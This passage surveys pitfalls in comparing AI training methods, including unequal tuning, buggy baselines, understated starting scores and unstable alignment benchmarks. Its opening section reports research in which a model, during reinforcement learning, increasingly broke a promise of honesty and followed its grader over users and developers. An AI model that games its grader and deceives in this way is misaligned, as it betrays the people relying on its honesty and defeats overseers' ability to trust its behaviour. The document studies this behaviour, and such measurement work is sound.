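Test scores can hide changes in what a model has learned to aim for. Online training can improve one score while lowering another. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO on user requests nearly doubled the AlpacaEval win rate but lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. A wider range of tests would catch such a drop. It is harder to detect a model that has learned to do whatever its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves like one that has learned the intended goal.

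*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model seeks reward by fine-tuning two copies of it on invented documents with opposite claims. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reverses the two. Both copies then do the same task. The more their behaviour depends on what the documents say about the grader, the more the model is seeking reward.

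The team applied this to different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest and could complete the work only by breaking the promise:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
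| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 points. In 14 coding evaluations involving harmless preferences, such as the style of quotation marks, the model at later stages also followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers more often on average, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the results changed comparatively little over the run, so the effect seems specific to graders.

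These are stages of a single online run, so they don't establish that offline training would have avoided the problem. RFT with the same verifier also selects answers that the grader accepts, so it could have a similar effect. But the results do affect how to read a comparison like Chaudhry's, in which GRPO gains about nine points of accuracy. Accuracy on problems with a correct grader won't reveal whether one method teaches a model to follow its grader more strongly than the other. Applying Højmark and colleagues' test to an RFT model and a GRPO model with equal accuracy would show whether the methods differ in this way.

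## Equal tuning effort and faulty baselines

A team normally tries several combinations of settings for a method and reports the best result. The more combinations it tries, the higher that result tends to be, even if the method is no better than its rival.

### How tuning alone produces a gain

Suppose a method's score depends on its settings and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 60. One trial then averages 55, and the best of $n$ trials averages

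$$50+10\cdot\frac{n}{n+1},$$

which is 59 for nine trials. A team that tries nine settings for its own method and one for the baseline will report an average gain of four points even if the two methods are equally good. In the invented example at the start, the team tried 2 settings for the old method and 20 for the new one. With the same ten-point spread, this difference alone would produce 2.9 of the four points.

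The best trial's score is partly luck. Suppose all nine settings are equally good, but the evaluation has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the top of the range that Lambert reports. The best of the nine will still score about 2.2 points above their average. If the team chooses its settings on one set of questions and reports the score on another, this part of the gain disappears, but any gain from better settings remains.

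Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to put two methods on the same tuning budget after the fact. If $\hat F(v)$ is the share of a team's trials that scored $v$ or less, and $\hat F(v^-)$ is the share that scored less than $v$, the expected best score from $n$ trials is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*]=\sum_v v\,\big(\hat F(v)^n-\hat F(v^-)^n\big).$$

The chance that all $n$ trials score at most $v$ is $\hat F(v)^n$, so the bracket is the chance that the best of them scores exactly $v$. If five trials scored 50, 52, 55, 57 and 60, the formula gives an expected best score of 54.8 for one trial, 56.8 for two and 58.8 for five. The calculation reuses trials the team has already run, and plotting the curve for both methods lets readers compare them at any equal number of trials.

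Dodge and colleagues tried this on text classifiers, running 50 random settings for each. On a sentiment task, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had a higher expected score than a neural network for budgets of fewer than 10 trials, but the neural network did better with more. They also compared three ways of representing words, with the budget measured in time. Simple word vectors were best under 2 hours, vectors from a pretrained language model were best between about 6 hours and a day, and fine-tuning that language model was best at around 10 days. An earlier paper had found that fine-tuning was worse than using the pretrained vectors, which was true only for the middle range of budgets.

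*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the formula slightly underestimates the expected maximum, because it allows the same trial to count twice among the $n$. The paper's corrected version averages the best score over every set of $n$ different trials, which raises the two-trial figure in the example from 56.8 to 57.3. In one of the paper's simulations with 25 trials, the original formula ranked the wrong network higher from $n=20$ onwards. With 50 trials, confidence intervals from resampling that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by $n=20$. The curves are therefore most reliable where $n$ is well below the number of trials run.

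The formula also assumes that the team drew its settings at random from a fixed range. Researchers who adjust settings by hand learn from each result, and even the choice of range reflects earlier experience. A published recipe, such as the one Chaudhry used for GRPO, includes the benefit of tuning that someone else did. The number of trials is therefore only a rough guide to whether two methods received equal effort.

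### How far settings move DPO and its variants

Much of the tuning problem in alignment research concerns DPO because so many papers use it as their baseline. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of several sizes from one family across a dense grid of settings and found that performance depends strongly on settings such as the learning rate and $\beta$. The settings with the lowest error on held-out pairs were only weakly related to those that did best on benchmarks, so that error is a poor basis for choosing settings. Mahadik concludes that DPO needs tuning for each model, dataset and goal. A DPO baseline with settings copied from another paper may therefore be weak even if those settings worked well there.

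Two of DPO's best-known variants change what the settings mean. SimPO drops the frozen starting model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\tfrac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should lead. ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one stage by adding a term to the SFT loss that raises the odds, $p/(1-p)$, of the preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one. A related method, ASFT, raises the odds of preferred answers and lowers the odds of dispreferred answers without comparing the two.

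Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, gave DPO and seven variants the same search over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. ORPO and ASFT originally had no $\beta$, so the team added one that scales the preference term, with a value of 1 giving the original term. For Llama 3.1 8B, tuning $\beta$ raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 points for ASFT. On summarization with a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 7.0 and 43.4 points. ASFT won 87.2% of those comparisons at its best settings, which implies a win rate of about 44% without the added parameter.

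Some of ORPO's gain, which is smaller than ASFT's, may be luck. The win rates at 8 billion parameters have standard errors of about 0.8 points, so the best of six equally good settings would beat any particular one by about a point on average. ASFT's gains are far too large for luck to explain.

In a separate experiment on the same base model, the team ran SFT first and then trained with only the preference term of the ORPO or ASFT loss. ORPO's win rate rose from 14.8% to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%, and ASFT's rose from 14.5% to 16.4%. More tuning doesn't explain the improvement, since the one-stage versions had up to 24 combinations of settings and up to two passes over the data, while the two-stage versions had three learning rates. The extra SFT doesn't explain it by itself either, because ORPO scored only 13.4% when it started from the SFT model but kept the SFT term in its loss.

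After the full search, the eight methods compared as follows. The summarization column gives win rates against reference summaries, and Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests:

| Method | Compares the two answers directly | Summarization, 3B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Yes | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Yes | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO with $\beta$ | Yes | 90.2% | 20.9% |
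| APO-Zero | No | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | No | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | No | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT with $\beta$ | No | 87.2% | 13.5% |

The Arena-Hard scores have intervals of ±1.5 to 2 points, so the four methods that compare answers directly are hard to tell apart. But as a group they did better than the other four. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, this one produced the largest gap. The same pattern appeared with Mistral 7B but not clearly with the 3-billion-parameter model. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that many of the advantages claimed for particular variants disappear after tuning. They chose settings for peak benchmark scores, which inflates every score a little, but the inflation should be similar across methods because each got an equal search.

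### Twenty variants with one set of settings

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* ran a larger comparison that kept the settings fixed and changed the loss. It tested DPO and 19 variants with five random seeds each, making 100 runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics. DPO averaged 49.8%. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9%, and the worst, SimPO, 38.2%.

Each of the 19 comparisons could produce a false winner by chance, so the study required a p-value below 0.0026, which is 0.05 divided by 19. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. ORPO led DPO by 4.1 points, but its p-value of 0.013 missed the threshold. Some correction of this kind is necessary because scores vary between seeds. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, so if all 19 variants were exactly as good as DPO and each had only one run,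 the luckiest would still score about four points above DPO's true average.

However, the result is only weak evidence that the variants are all equally good. With five runs each and that standard deviation, a variant has to lead by about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. Its true advantage has to be nearly 8 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The paper puts the detectable difference at 1 point, which these figures don't support. The 100 runs make a very large gain over DPO unlikely, but a gain of three or four points is still quite possible.

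The fixed settings are also a problem. The text describes them as each method's published defaults, but the configuration tables list the same learning rate for all eight main algorithms and $\beta=0.1$ for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. That value has a very different effect in SimPO, because DPO sums the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens and SimPO averages them. If the sums for two 100-token answers differ by 10, multiplying by $\beta$ gives 1 in DPO. In SimPO, averaging first reduces the difference to 0.1, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.01.

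SimPO's margin makes the mismatch worse. The preferred answer has to lead by $\gamma/\beta$ in average log-probability before the loss treats the pair as correctly ordered. With the study's $\gamma$ of 0.5, the required lead is 5, so the preferred answer's tokens have to be about 148 times as likely as the other answer's on (geometric) average. Answers written by the same model will rarely start anywhere near that far apart, so SimPO keeps pushing hard on almost every pair. Other variants also showed signs of unsuitable settings. SPPO's loss climbed to 84, and BetaDPO was extremely unstable.

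The paper defends fixed settings as realistic, since many practitioners use defaults, and says tuning is unlikely to change the conclusion. The defense is fair for someone who plans to swap one loss for another without tuning. The prediction is less convincing, because ORPO was already four points ahead and Gorbatovski and colleagues gained 3.46 points by tuning its $\beta$, although on a different task. The study's roughly 240 runs cost about $705 in computing, so the 180 runs needed to try nine settings for each of the 20 variants would have been affordable.

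The other main finding is that the ranking reverses between 3 and 7 billion parameters:

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter models used LoRA, unlike the smaller ones, but in a check at 3 billion parameters, LoRA and full training gave similar results. Answer format is a better explanation, because the scoring program accepted only answers in the expected form. With a more flexible program, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% instead of 10.7%, so most of the low scores in that column reflect formatting.

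Format also explains most of SimPO's lead over SFT at 7 billion parameters. Based on the paper's reported differences between strict and flexible scoring, SimPO would score about 80.9% and SFT about 80.3% with flexible scoring, which cuts the lead from 9.4 points to 0.6. The reversal is therefore mainly evidence about which methods teach a model to format its answer as the scoring program expects. It may also reflect the fixed settings, which could suit one model size better than another.

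The training code also never passed the random seed to the component that shuffles the data, so many runs that should have differed were identical. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds. Li, the study's author, fixed the code and retrained five methods at that size, and their ranking stayed the same. The main SFT, DPO and SimPO results at 7 billion parameters still show no variation between seeds, so they are effectively single runs. In the 100-run comparison, 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical losses for all five seeds, yet the reported accuracies differ between seeds for every variant, and this inconsistency is unexplained.

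### Tuning in recent papers on new methods

Newer papers vary in how they handle the baseline's tuning. *ξ-DPO* (2026) introduces a variant that beat the best SimPO results, which had taken several rounds of careful tuning, and presents lower tuning effort as an advantage of the method. That would be a real benefit to people using it. Comparing the two methods' expected-best curves would be the natural test, because a method that needs little tuning should lead clearly after one or two trials, even if it doesn't lead after 50.

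*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a win rate of 64.7% against DPO for one version of its method. The comparison used one seed, and the paper notes that its confidence intervals don't account for choosing a configuration. It presents results for 12 configurations to show how sensitive the method is, not to pick a winner. One interval runs from 45.8% to 58.7%, which implies a standard error of about 3.3 points. If a team tried 12 configurations exactly as good as DPO, with independent errors of this size, the best measured win rate would be about 55%. A lead of almost 15 points is larger than this kind of luck would normally produce, but one seed can't show how much of it would survive retraining.

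*The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) is a better model. It compares its method, Deletion Tuning, with ordinary full fine-tuning. The researchers tried several learning rates for that baseline under both SFT and GRPO, and several strengths of the KL penalty under GRPO. None of these settings changed the outcome of the comparison. They also published the scores for all 12 settings they tried for their own method on school mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which lets readers calculate how much choosing the best setting helped. The scores ranged from 82.0% to 83.6% and averaged 82.9%, so that choice added only about 0.6 points.

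### Software bugs that weakened the baseline

Careful tuning does little good if the baseline's code is faulty. For example, several papers on mathematical reasoning proposed mixed-policy methods, which combine SFT and reinforcement learning in one stage, and reported that they outperformed the standard pipeline of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* traces much of this advantage to two bugs in widely used training software.

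The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that helps large models fit into limited memory. A processor often can't handle a whole batch of examples at once, so the software splits the batch into micro-batches, adds up the changes computed from each one, and then updates the model. To save memory, DeepSpeed can run the update on the computer's main processor. From September 2024, it sent only the first micro-batch's changes there, so the other micro-batches were processed but the model learned nothing from them.

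The smaller bug was in how the software averaged the loss. SFT should give every answer token equal weight, but the software averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged the results. If one batch has 100 answer tokens and another has 900, each batch counts for half, so a token in the short batch has nine times the weight of a token in the long one. The bug does no harm in pretraining, where every batch has the same number of tokens.

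The researchers repaired the bugs separately and retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version. The scores are averages over six benchmarks:

| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF, with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Only the averaging bug repaired | 49.1 |
| Only the DeepSpeed bug repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| verl, an independent program | 53.8 |

The bugs thus lowered the baseline's score by 5.7 points. The mixed methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the larger bug affected only the baseline. The close match between the repaired software and verl is good evidence that the repairs are correct.

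Some baselines were weak because of poor training settings rather than bugs. The SFT baseline for SRFT, one of the mixed methods, used a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers used and a batch twice as large. With those settings, the researchers got 48.3 instead of 53.8, so the poor settings lowered the score almost as much as the bugs did. With the better baseline, SRFT's lead over SFT falls from 7.6 points to 2.1.

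They then compared the repaired pipeline with five mixed methods. All used the same base model and about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1:

| Method | How it uses the example solutions | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Trains on them | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | Trains on them first | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY | Adds them to the model's rollouts | 50.1 | 57.8 |
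| ReLIFT | Alternates SFT with reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| SRFT | Combines both losses in every batch | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | Has the model continue from their opening parts | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| HPT | Uses them when every rollout fails | 52.7 | 59.0 |

The standard pipeline beat every mixed method on mathematics, including SRFT by 3.8 points, but SRFT led by 2.6 points outside mathematics. Most of the mixed-method scores come from the original papers. The researchers re-ran LUFFY and ReLIFT with one seed each, and the table uses their ReLIFT scores because the published ones are incomplete. Their LUFFY run scored 46.3 on mathematics, almost four points below the published figure, so a comparison with the re-runs alone would have exaggerated the pipeline's lead.

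All these methods trained for 500 reinforcement learning steps, but the standard pipeline also had a separate SFT stage, so a shorter version of it is a better equal-budget test. With only 50 reinforcement learning steps and a higher learning rate, the pipeline scored 55.6 on mathematics and used 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT. Its lead over these two methods doesn't depend on extra compute.

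The gap was much larger on Llama 3.1 8B, where the pipeline scored 43.7 and the best mixed method 21.5. Llama's pretraining included less mathematics, so the model rarely solved problems at first and reinforcement learning had few successes to reward. SFT fixed that before reinforcement learning began. Three of the five mixed-method scores for Llama come from papers that used a different prompt format, which may account for part of the gap.

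The results overturn the published comparisons, but mixed training could still help a model that has already had good SFT. None of the papers tested this, because they presented their methods as replacements for the two-stage pipeline. The DeepSpeed bug could also have affected other studies that ran SFT through popular programs such as TRL and LLaMA-Factory with the same memory-saving option.

### Understated scores before training

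A paper can also overstate a gain by underestimating the starting model's score. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Some had reported large improvements from random rewards, a single training example or the model's own confidence. Chandak and colleagues compared the papers' scores for the starting models with official results and standardized tests, and found that most of the papers' scores were much too low. In several cases, the trained model scored below the properly measured starting model.

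The best-known of the seven papers, on "spurious rewards", trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It gave the untrained model a score of about 49%, while a standardized evaluation gives 64.3%. The last column below shows what remains of each gain if the trained model's score stays the same:

| What the training rewarded | Reported gain | Gain over 64.3% |
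|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | About 14 |
| The model's most common answer | 26.5 points | About 11 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 points | About 9 |
| Correct answers to a single problem | 24.4 points | About 9 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 points | About 6 |
| The right format | 16.4 points | About 1 |

Random rewards achieved about three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards in the original figures, but less than half when measured from the higher starting score. Much of the surprising result could therefore come from the model learning to present its answers properly, which better prompts and sampling settings can achieve without training.

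The weakness of this argument is that nobody re-scored the trained models in the same way. If the standardized evaluation also raised their scores by 15 points, the original gains would remain. Training had probably already fixed many of the formatting problems, so the increase may well be smaller, but the comparison can't show this. Some of the official scores also came from prompts with worked examples, while the trained models had none. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't entirely fair, but argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt. They ask researchers to publish model weights and individual answers so others can check.

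Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, did score both sides in the same way. They used one evaluation program, the right prompt format for each model and sampling settings tuned for each. They repeated the AIME competition tests ten times and MATH-500 three times. The table shows some of their results:

| Starting model | Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
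|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | None | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | None | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7% | 10.7% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen's own instruction tuning | 15.7% | 10.7% | 82.9% |

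Most reinforcement learning applied to R1-Distill, which had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, brought no significant improvement. The Open-RS models' developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but Open-RS2's 2.6-point lead on AIME 2024 is less than one standard error. DeepScaleR was the exception, with clear gains across the benchmarks.

Reinforcement learning on the Qwen2.5-Math base model raised MATH-500 scores by 12 to 15 points. This is close to the 14-point gain that remains for correct rewards in the spurious-rewards paper after correction, so the corrected figure is plausible. But Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored higher, so anyone who could download it had little reason to use the reinforcement-learned models instead. The gains on AIME 2024 also mostly failed to carry over to AIME 2025, which suggests that researchers had fitted their methods to the older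 test.

A single evaluation on such a small test is of little use. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing only the random seed for sampling produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across the small benchmarks. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different hardware moved them by up to 8. A team that tries several temperatures for its own model but only the default for the baseline gives its model extra tuning, even if training was equal.

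These surprising results also depend on the base model's existing ability. *Mirage or Method?*, an ICLR 2026 paper, tested several of these claims on different models and tasks. Many held only where the model could already solve the problems if given enough attempts. On harder tasks, training on a single example or with inaccurate rewards achieved little, while standard reinforcement learning still worked. A weak reward can therefore look as good as a correct one on a task the model has nearly mastered.

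### A plain recipe at a similar compute budget

Elaborate methods may also look necessary because nobody has trained the simple one for long enough. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two mathematics models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Other teams had divided training into several stages, changed settings during training, penalized long answers or selected problems by difficulty. *JustRL* used plain GRPO with one stage, fixed settings and a common adjustment to the limit on each update. The run on R1-Distill took about 15 days on 32 processors, or 11,500 processor-hours.

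A model trained with the plain recipe averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.1% for ProRL-V2, which used nine training stages. With the same settings on a second starting model, the plain recipe scored 64.3%, compared with 63.8% for a method that used specially prepared hints. Adding explicit length penalties or a more tolerant verifier made the plain recipe worse. The plain recipe's leads are small, and the paper doesn't give results from repeated training runs, so the safest conclusion is that it matched the more complex methods.

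He et al. say that their method used half as much compute as ProRL-V2, based on estimates of 140 billion tokens for their run and 280 billion for ProRL-V2. The second estimate assumes that ProRL-V2 discarded half its rollouts because they came from problems that were too easy or too hard. Without that assumption, the two budgets are about equal. Both estimates also count every answer at its maximum permitted length. The limit in He et al.'s run was 16,000 tokens, but answers soon averaged only 4,000 to 5,000, so the run generated far fewer tokens than estimated.

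By the same method of counting, a rival, DeepScaleR, used between a tenth and a third as many tokens as the plain recipe and scored 44.9%. He and colleagues haven't shown how the plain recipe would score at that smaller budget. Their result is most useful to researchers who want to add another technique to an already complicated method, and who now have a simple baseline to beat at a known, large budget.

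### Evaluation settings that reverse a ranking

The examples of mismeasured scores so far come from mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Alignment benchmarks leave more choices to the evaluator. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5) on five such benchmarks. It varied the prompt template, the sampling settings, the number of examples in the prompt and the scoring method, which was either to extract an answer from the model's text or to check which of the given options the model assigned the highest probability. This produced 48 configurations for four benchmarks and 12 for the fifth.

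For each pair of models, they counted the configurations in which the first scored higher, $N_+$, and those in which the second did, $N_-$. The share that goes against the majority is

$$\rho=\frac{\min(N_+,N_-)}{\text{number of configurations}},$$

so 0 means that the ranking never reverses and 0.5 means that the configurations are evenly split. The table gives the value for the least stable pair on each benchmark, and how many of the six possible rankings of the three models occurred:

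| Benchmark | What it tests | Highest $\rho$ | Rankings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.48 | 5 of 6 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.44 | 4 of 6 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 0.35 | 5 of 6 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | 0.29 | 6 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 0.25 | 3 of 6 |

An evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models on XSTest by choosing different evaluation configurations, without changing the models or the questions. Five of the six were still possible after excluding less conventional configurations, such as highly random sampling or prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning.

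Part of the instability comes from combining two kinds of scoring. On TruthfulQA, the highest $\rho$ fell from 0.48 to 0.36 when Li and colleagues used only answers extracted from text, and to zero when they used only the likelihood of the given options. On XSTest and ToxiGen, using only extracted answers didn't make the rankings more stable. The study compares finished models rather than training methods, and all three models ran in a compressed form suited to consumer hardware. Two versions of one model may respond more similarly to a prompt change than models from different developers do, so their ranking might be more stable.

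Baseline scores copied from other papers may not be comparable with a team's own measurements. Li and colleagues ran the same Qwen model through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, partly because the packages score different things under the same benchmark name. A team that copies a baseline score obtained with one package and evaluates its own model with another could report a 20-point gain that comes entirely from the difference between packages.

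## Why equal-budget comparisons are rarely run

Nobody seems to have counted how often alignment papers give the baseline the same budget as the new method. The closest evidence comes from audits of machine learning papers in general, and most of these audits check whether a paper reports the resources its experiments used. A team that doesn't report them may still have run an equal-budget comparison, but readers can't tell.

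### What audits have found

In their *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux asked authors at both conferences how they ran their experiments. Papers typically had about four baselines, and most authors said they had tuned them. Almost half of those who tuned anything did it by hand, and they usually tried fewer than 50 settings. Only 35.6% of the NeurIPS authors and 48.6% of the ICLR authors replied, and careful authors may have been more likely to reply. An author can also truthfully report a tuned baseline after trying three settings for it and forty for the new method.

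*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (McGinness, Pagendam and Offner, 2026) used a language model to read all 5,285 main-track papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found that about 40% report computing costs in some form. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for more specific information in 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. Its language model found the number of processors in only 16.5% of them, but it missed some. In a sample of 312 papers, it found the number in 116, while people found it in 172. If it missed the same proportion elsewhere, the true share is about 24%. Over a third of the 5,889 papers were about post-training, the stage that includes alignment methods.

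The compute figures that papers report are often too low. Hao and colleagues asked first authors how many processors they had used and could compare the answer with the paper in 140 cases. The author had used more than the paper showed in 65 of them, and fewer in 21. Some respondents said the extra processors could have gone to experiments that they left out of the paper. Budget counts tend to miss failed attempts and tuning runs.

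The number of processors used is of little use without knowing how long they ran. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that 92 of 240 language processing papers that mention using processors gave some indication of how much compute they used. Some gave durations and others gave numbers of runs or tokens, so the figures could not be converted into processor-hours without further assumptions. The cost of running a finished system is even harder to find. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) includes eight papers that introduce tests for AI agents, and none reports this cost.

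*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) comes closer to the question of equal budgets. It reviews comparisons between specialized models and large general-purpose ones, and checks the twelve it relies on most. Four of the twelve controlled for or reported compute. Three of those four included an actual quantity, which was decisive for interpreting the result. Twelve comparisons from another field can't establish how often alignment papers control for or report compute, and none of the other audits reports results for alignment papers separately.

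### What seven method papers held equal

Practice varies among the papers that introduced or promoted particular methods. The seven in the table below are a hand-picked sample, so the table can't show how common each practice is.

| Method | Baseline | Held equal | Left unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, dialogue test (2023) | Best-of-128 | Preference data | Answers per question: 1 against 128 |
| RLAIF (2023) | Reinforcement learning from human labels | Number of labels | Price of the labels |
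| J-BOND (2024) | A standard reinforcement learning algorithm | Starting model | Answers sampled per prompt: 3 against 2 |
| RAFT++ (2025) | GRPO | Problems and sampled answers per round | Number of answers used for training |
| RLP (2025) | Next-token training | Input text in one test, approximate compute in another | Compute in one test, text in the other |
| SRFT (2025) | SFT | Base model and example solutions | Compute, and the quality of the settings |
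| Bhat's program learning (2026) | Other teams' published models | Roughly, either data or model size | Training compute and base model |

Of the seven papers, only the RLP paper built a comparison around equal training compute. Papers on DPO's variants are also hard to compare with one another. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* points out that each uses its own base models, datasets and tests, so readers can't tell from the original KTO and SimPO papers which method is better.

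Some of this variety is unavoidable. When two methods use different resources, equalizing one resource makes another unequal, as with text and compute in the RLP tests. In the DPO dialogue test, equal compute per answer would have eliminated the best-of-128 baseline by reducing it to best-of-1, which is a single ordinary answer from the same model. Researchers have no agreed rule for such cases, so they choose for themselves, and the choice affects the result, as it did for the size of RLP's lead.

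But disagreement over what to equalize can't explain every row. The standard algorithm in the J-BOND test could have drawn a third answer per prompt. SRFT's baseline had a learning rate ten times lower than comparable papers use, and nobody argues that a baseline should.

### How much of it is expense

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) argue in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that strong evidence that one algorithm beats another ideally requires many trials with different data samples, starting values and settings. They write that this is "prohibitively expensive, and corners are cut".

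Whether that is true depends on the size of the experiment. The median paper in Hao and colleagues' audit used four processors, and the median project in their survey lasted 123 days. Running four processors day and night for that long gives about 11,800 processor-hours. The table compares this with three experiments, ignoring differences in the speed of the hardware:

| Experiment | Processor-hours | Time on four processors |
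|---|---|---|
| Li's comparison of post-training algorithms, about 240 runs | 235 | 2.4 days |
| One run of the plain recipe in *JustRL* | 11,500 | 120 days |
| Khatri and colleagues' longest run | 100,000 | 2.9 years |

A typical team could repeat Li's whole study in a weekend, so limited compute is a poor excuse when the models are small. Equal tuning doesn't have to increase total compute either. A team that tries 20 settings for its own method and 2 for the baseline could instead try 11 for each, which takes no more compute if the baseline's runs are no longer than the new method's.

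One *JustRL* run would occupy the same team's processors for the entire project, leaving no compute for a second method. At the H100 price given earlier, trying nine settings, each for as long as Khatri and colleagues' run, would cost about $2.5 million per method. At this scale, expense alone is enough to explain why equal-budget comparisons are rarely run.

Small experiments would avoid the problem if their results carried over to large ones. Li's rankings of methods changed between 3 and 7 billion parameters, though answer format explains much of that change. Li's modest budget also limited the comparison. Training all the weights at 7 billion parameters was infeasible on the available hardware. Reinforcement learning needed two processors per run instead of one, and Li left it out at 3 and 7 billion parameters. It scored highest at 1.5 billion, but the study can't show whether it would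 have kept that lead in the larger models.

### Prices and budgets that stay private

Comparing a method that uses human labels with one that uses compute on an equal budget requires knowing what the labels cost. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) found 703 papers at three language-processing conferences that had used crowdworkers, of which 122 (17%) discussed payment. Reporting has improved since. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. Papers gave a specific rate of pay for 18.1% of the tasks in 2018 to 2021 and 31.8% in 2022 to 2025. For 36.7% of the later tasks, they didn't mention compensation.

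These shares may be too favourable, because the team searched for papers with "annotation" in the title or abstract. Papers also tended to give fewer details when people judged a model's output than when they built a dataset, and win rates in alignment research come from judging output. To convert an hourly wage into a price per label, the reader also needs to know how many labels an annotator completes in an hour.

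Missing prices make equal-budget comparisons harder for readers and later researchers. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, had to base their price for human preference pairs on a bill from 2022. The original authors have less of an excuse, because they usually know what they paid. If both methods train on the same pairs, the comparison doesn't require a price.

Companies that sell closed models disclose less about their training compute. In December 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. An outside team that used such an estimate to match Claude's budget would usually have used too much compute. The new figure is only an upper limit and doesn't separate alignment training from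 the rest, so outsiders can't use it to build an equal-budget baseline for Claude.

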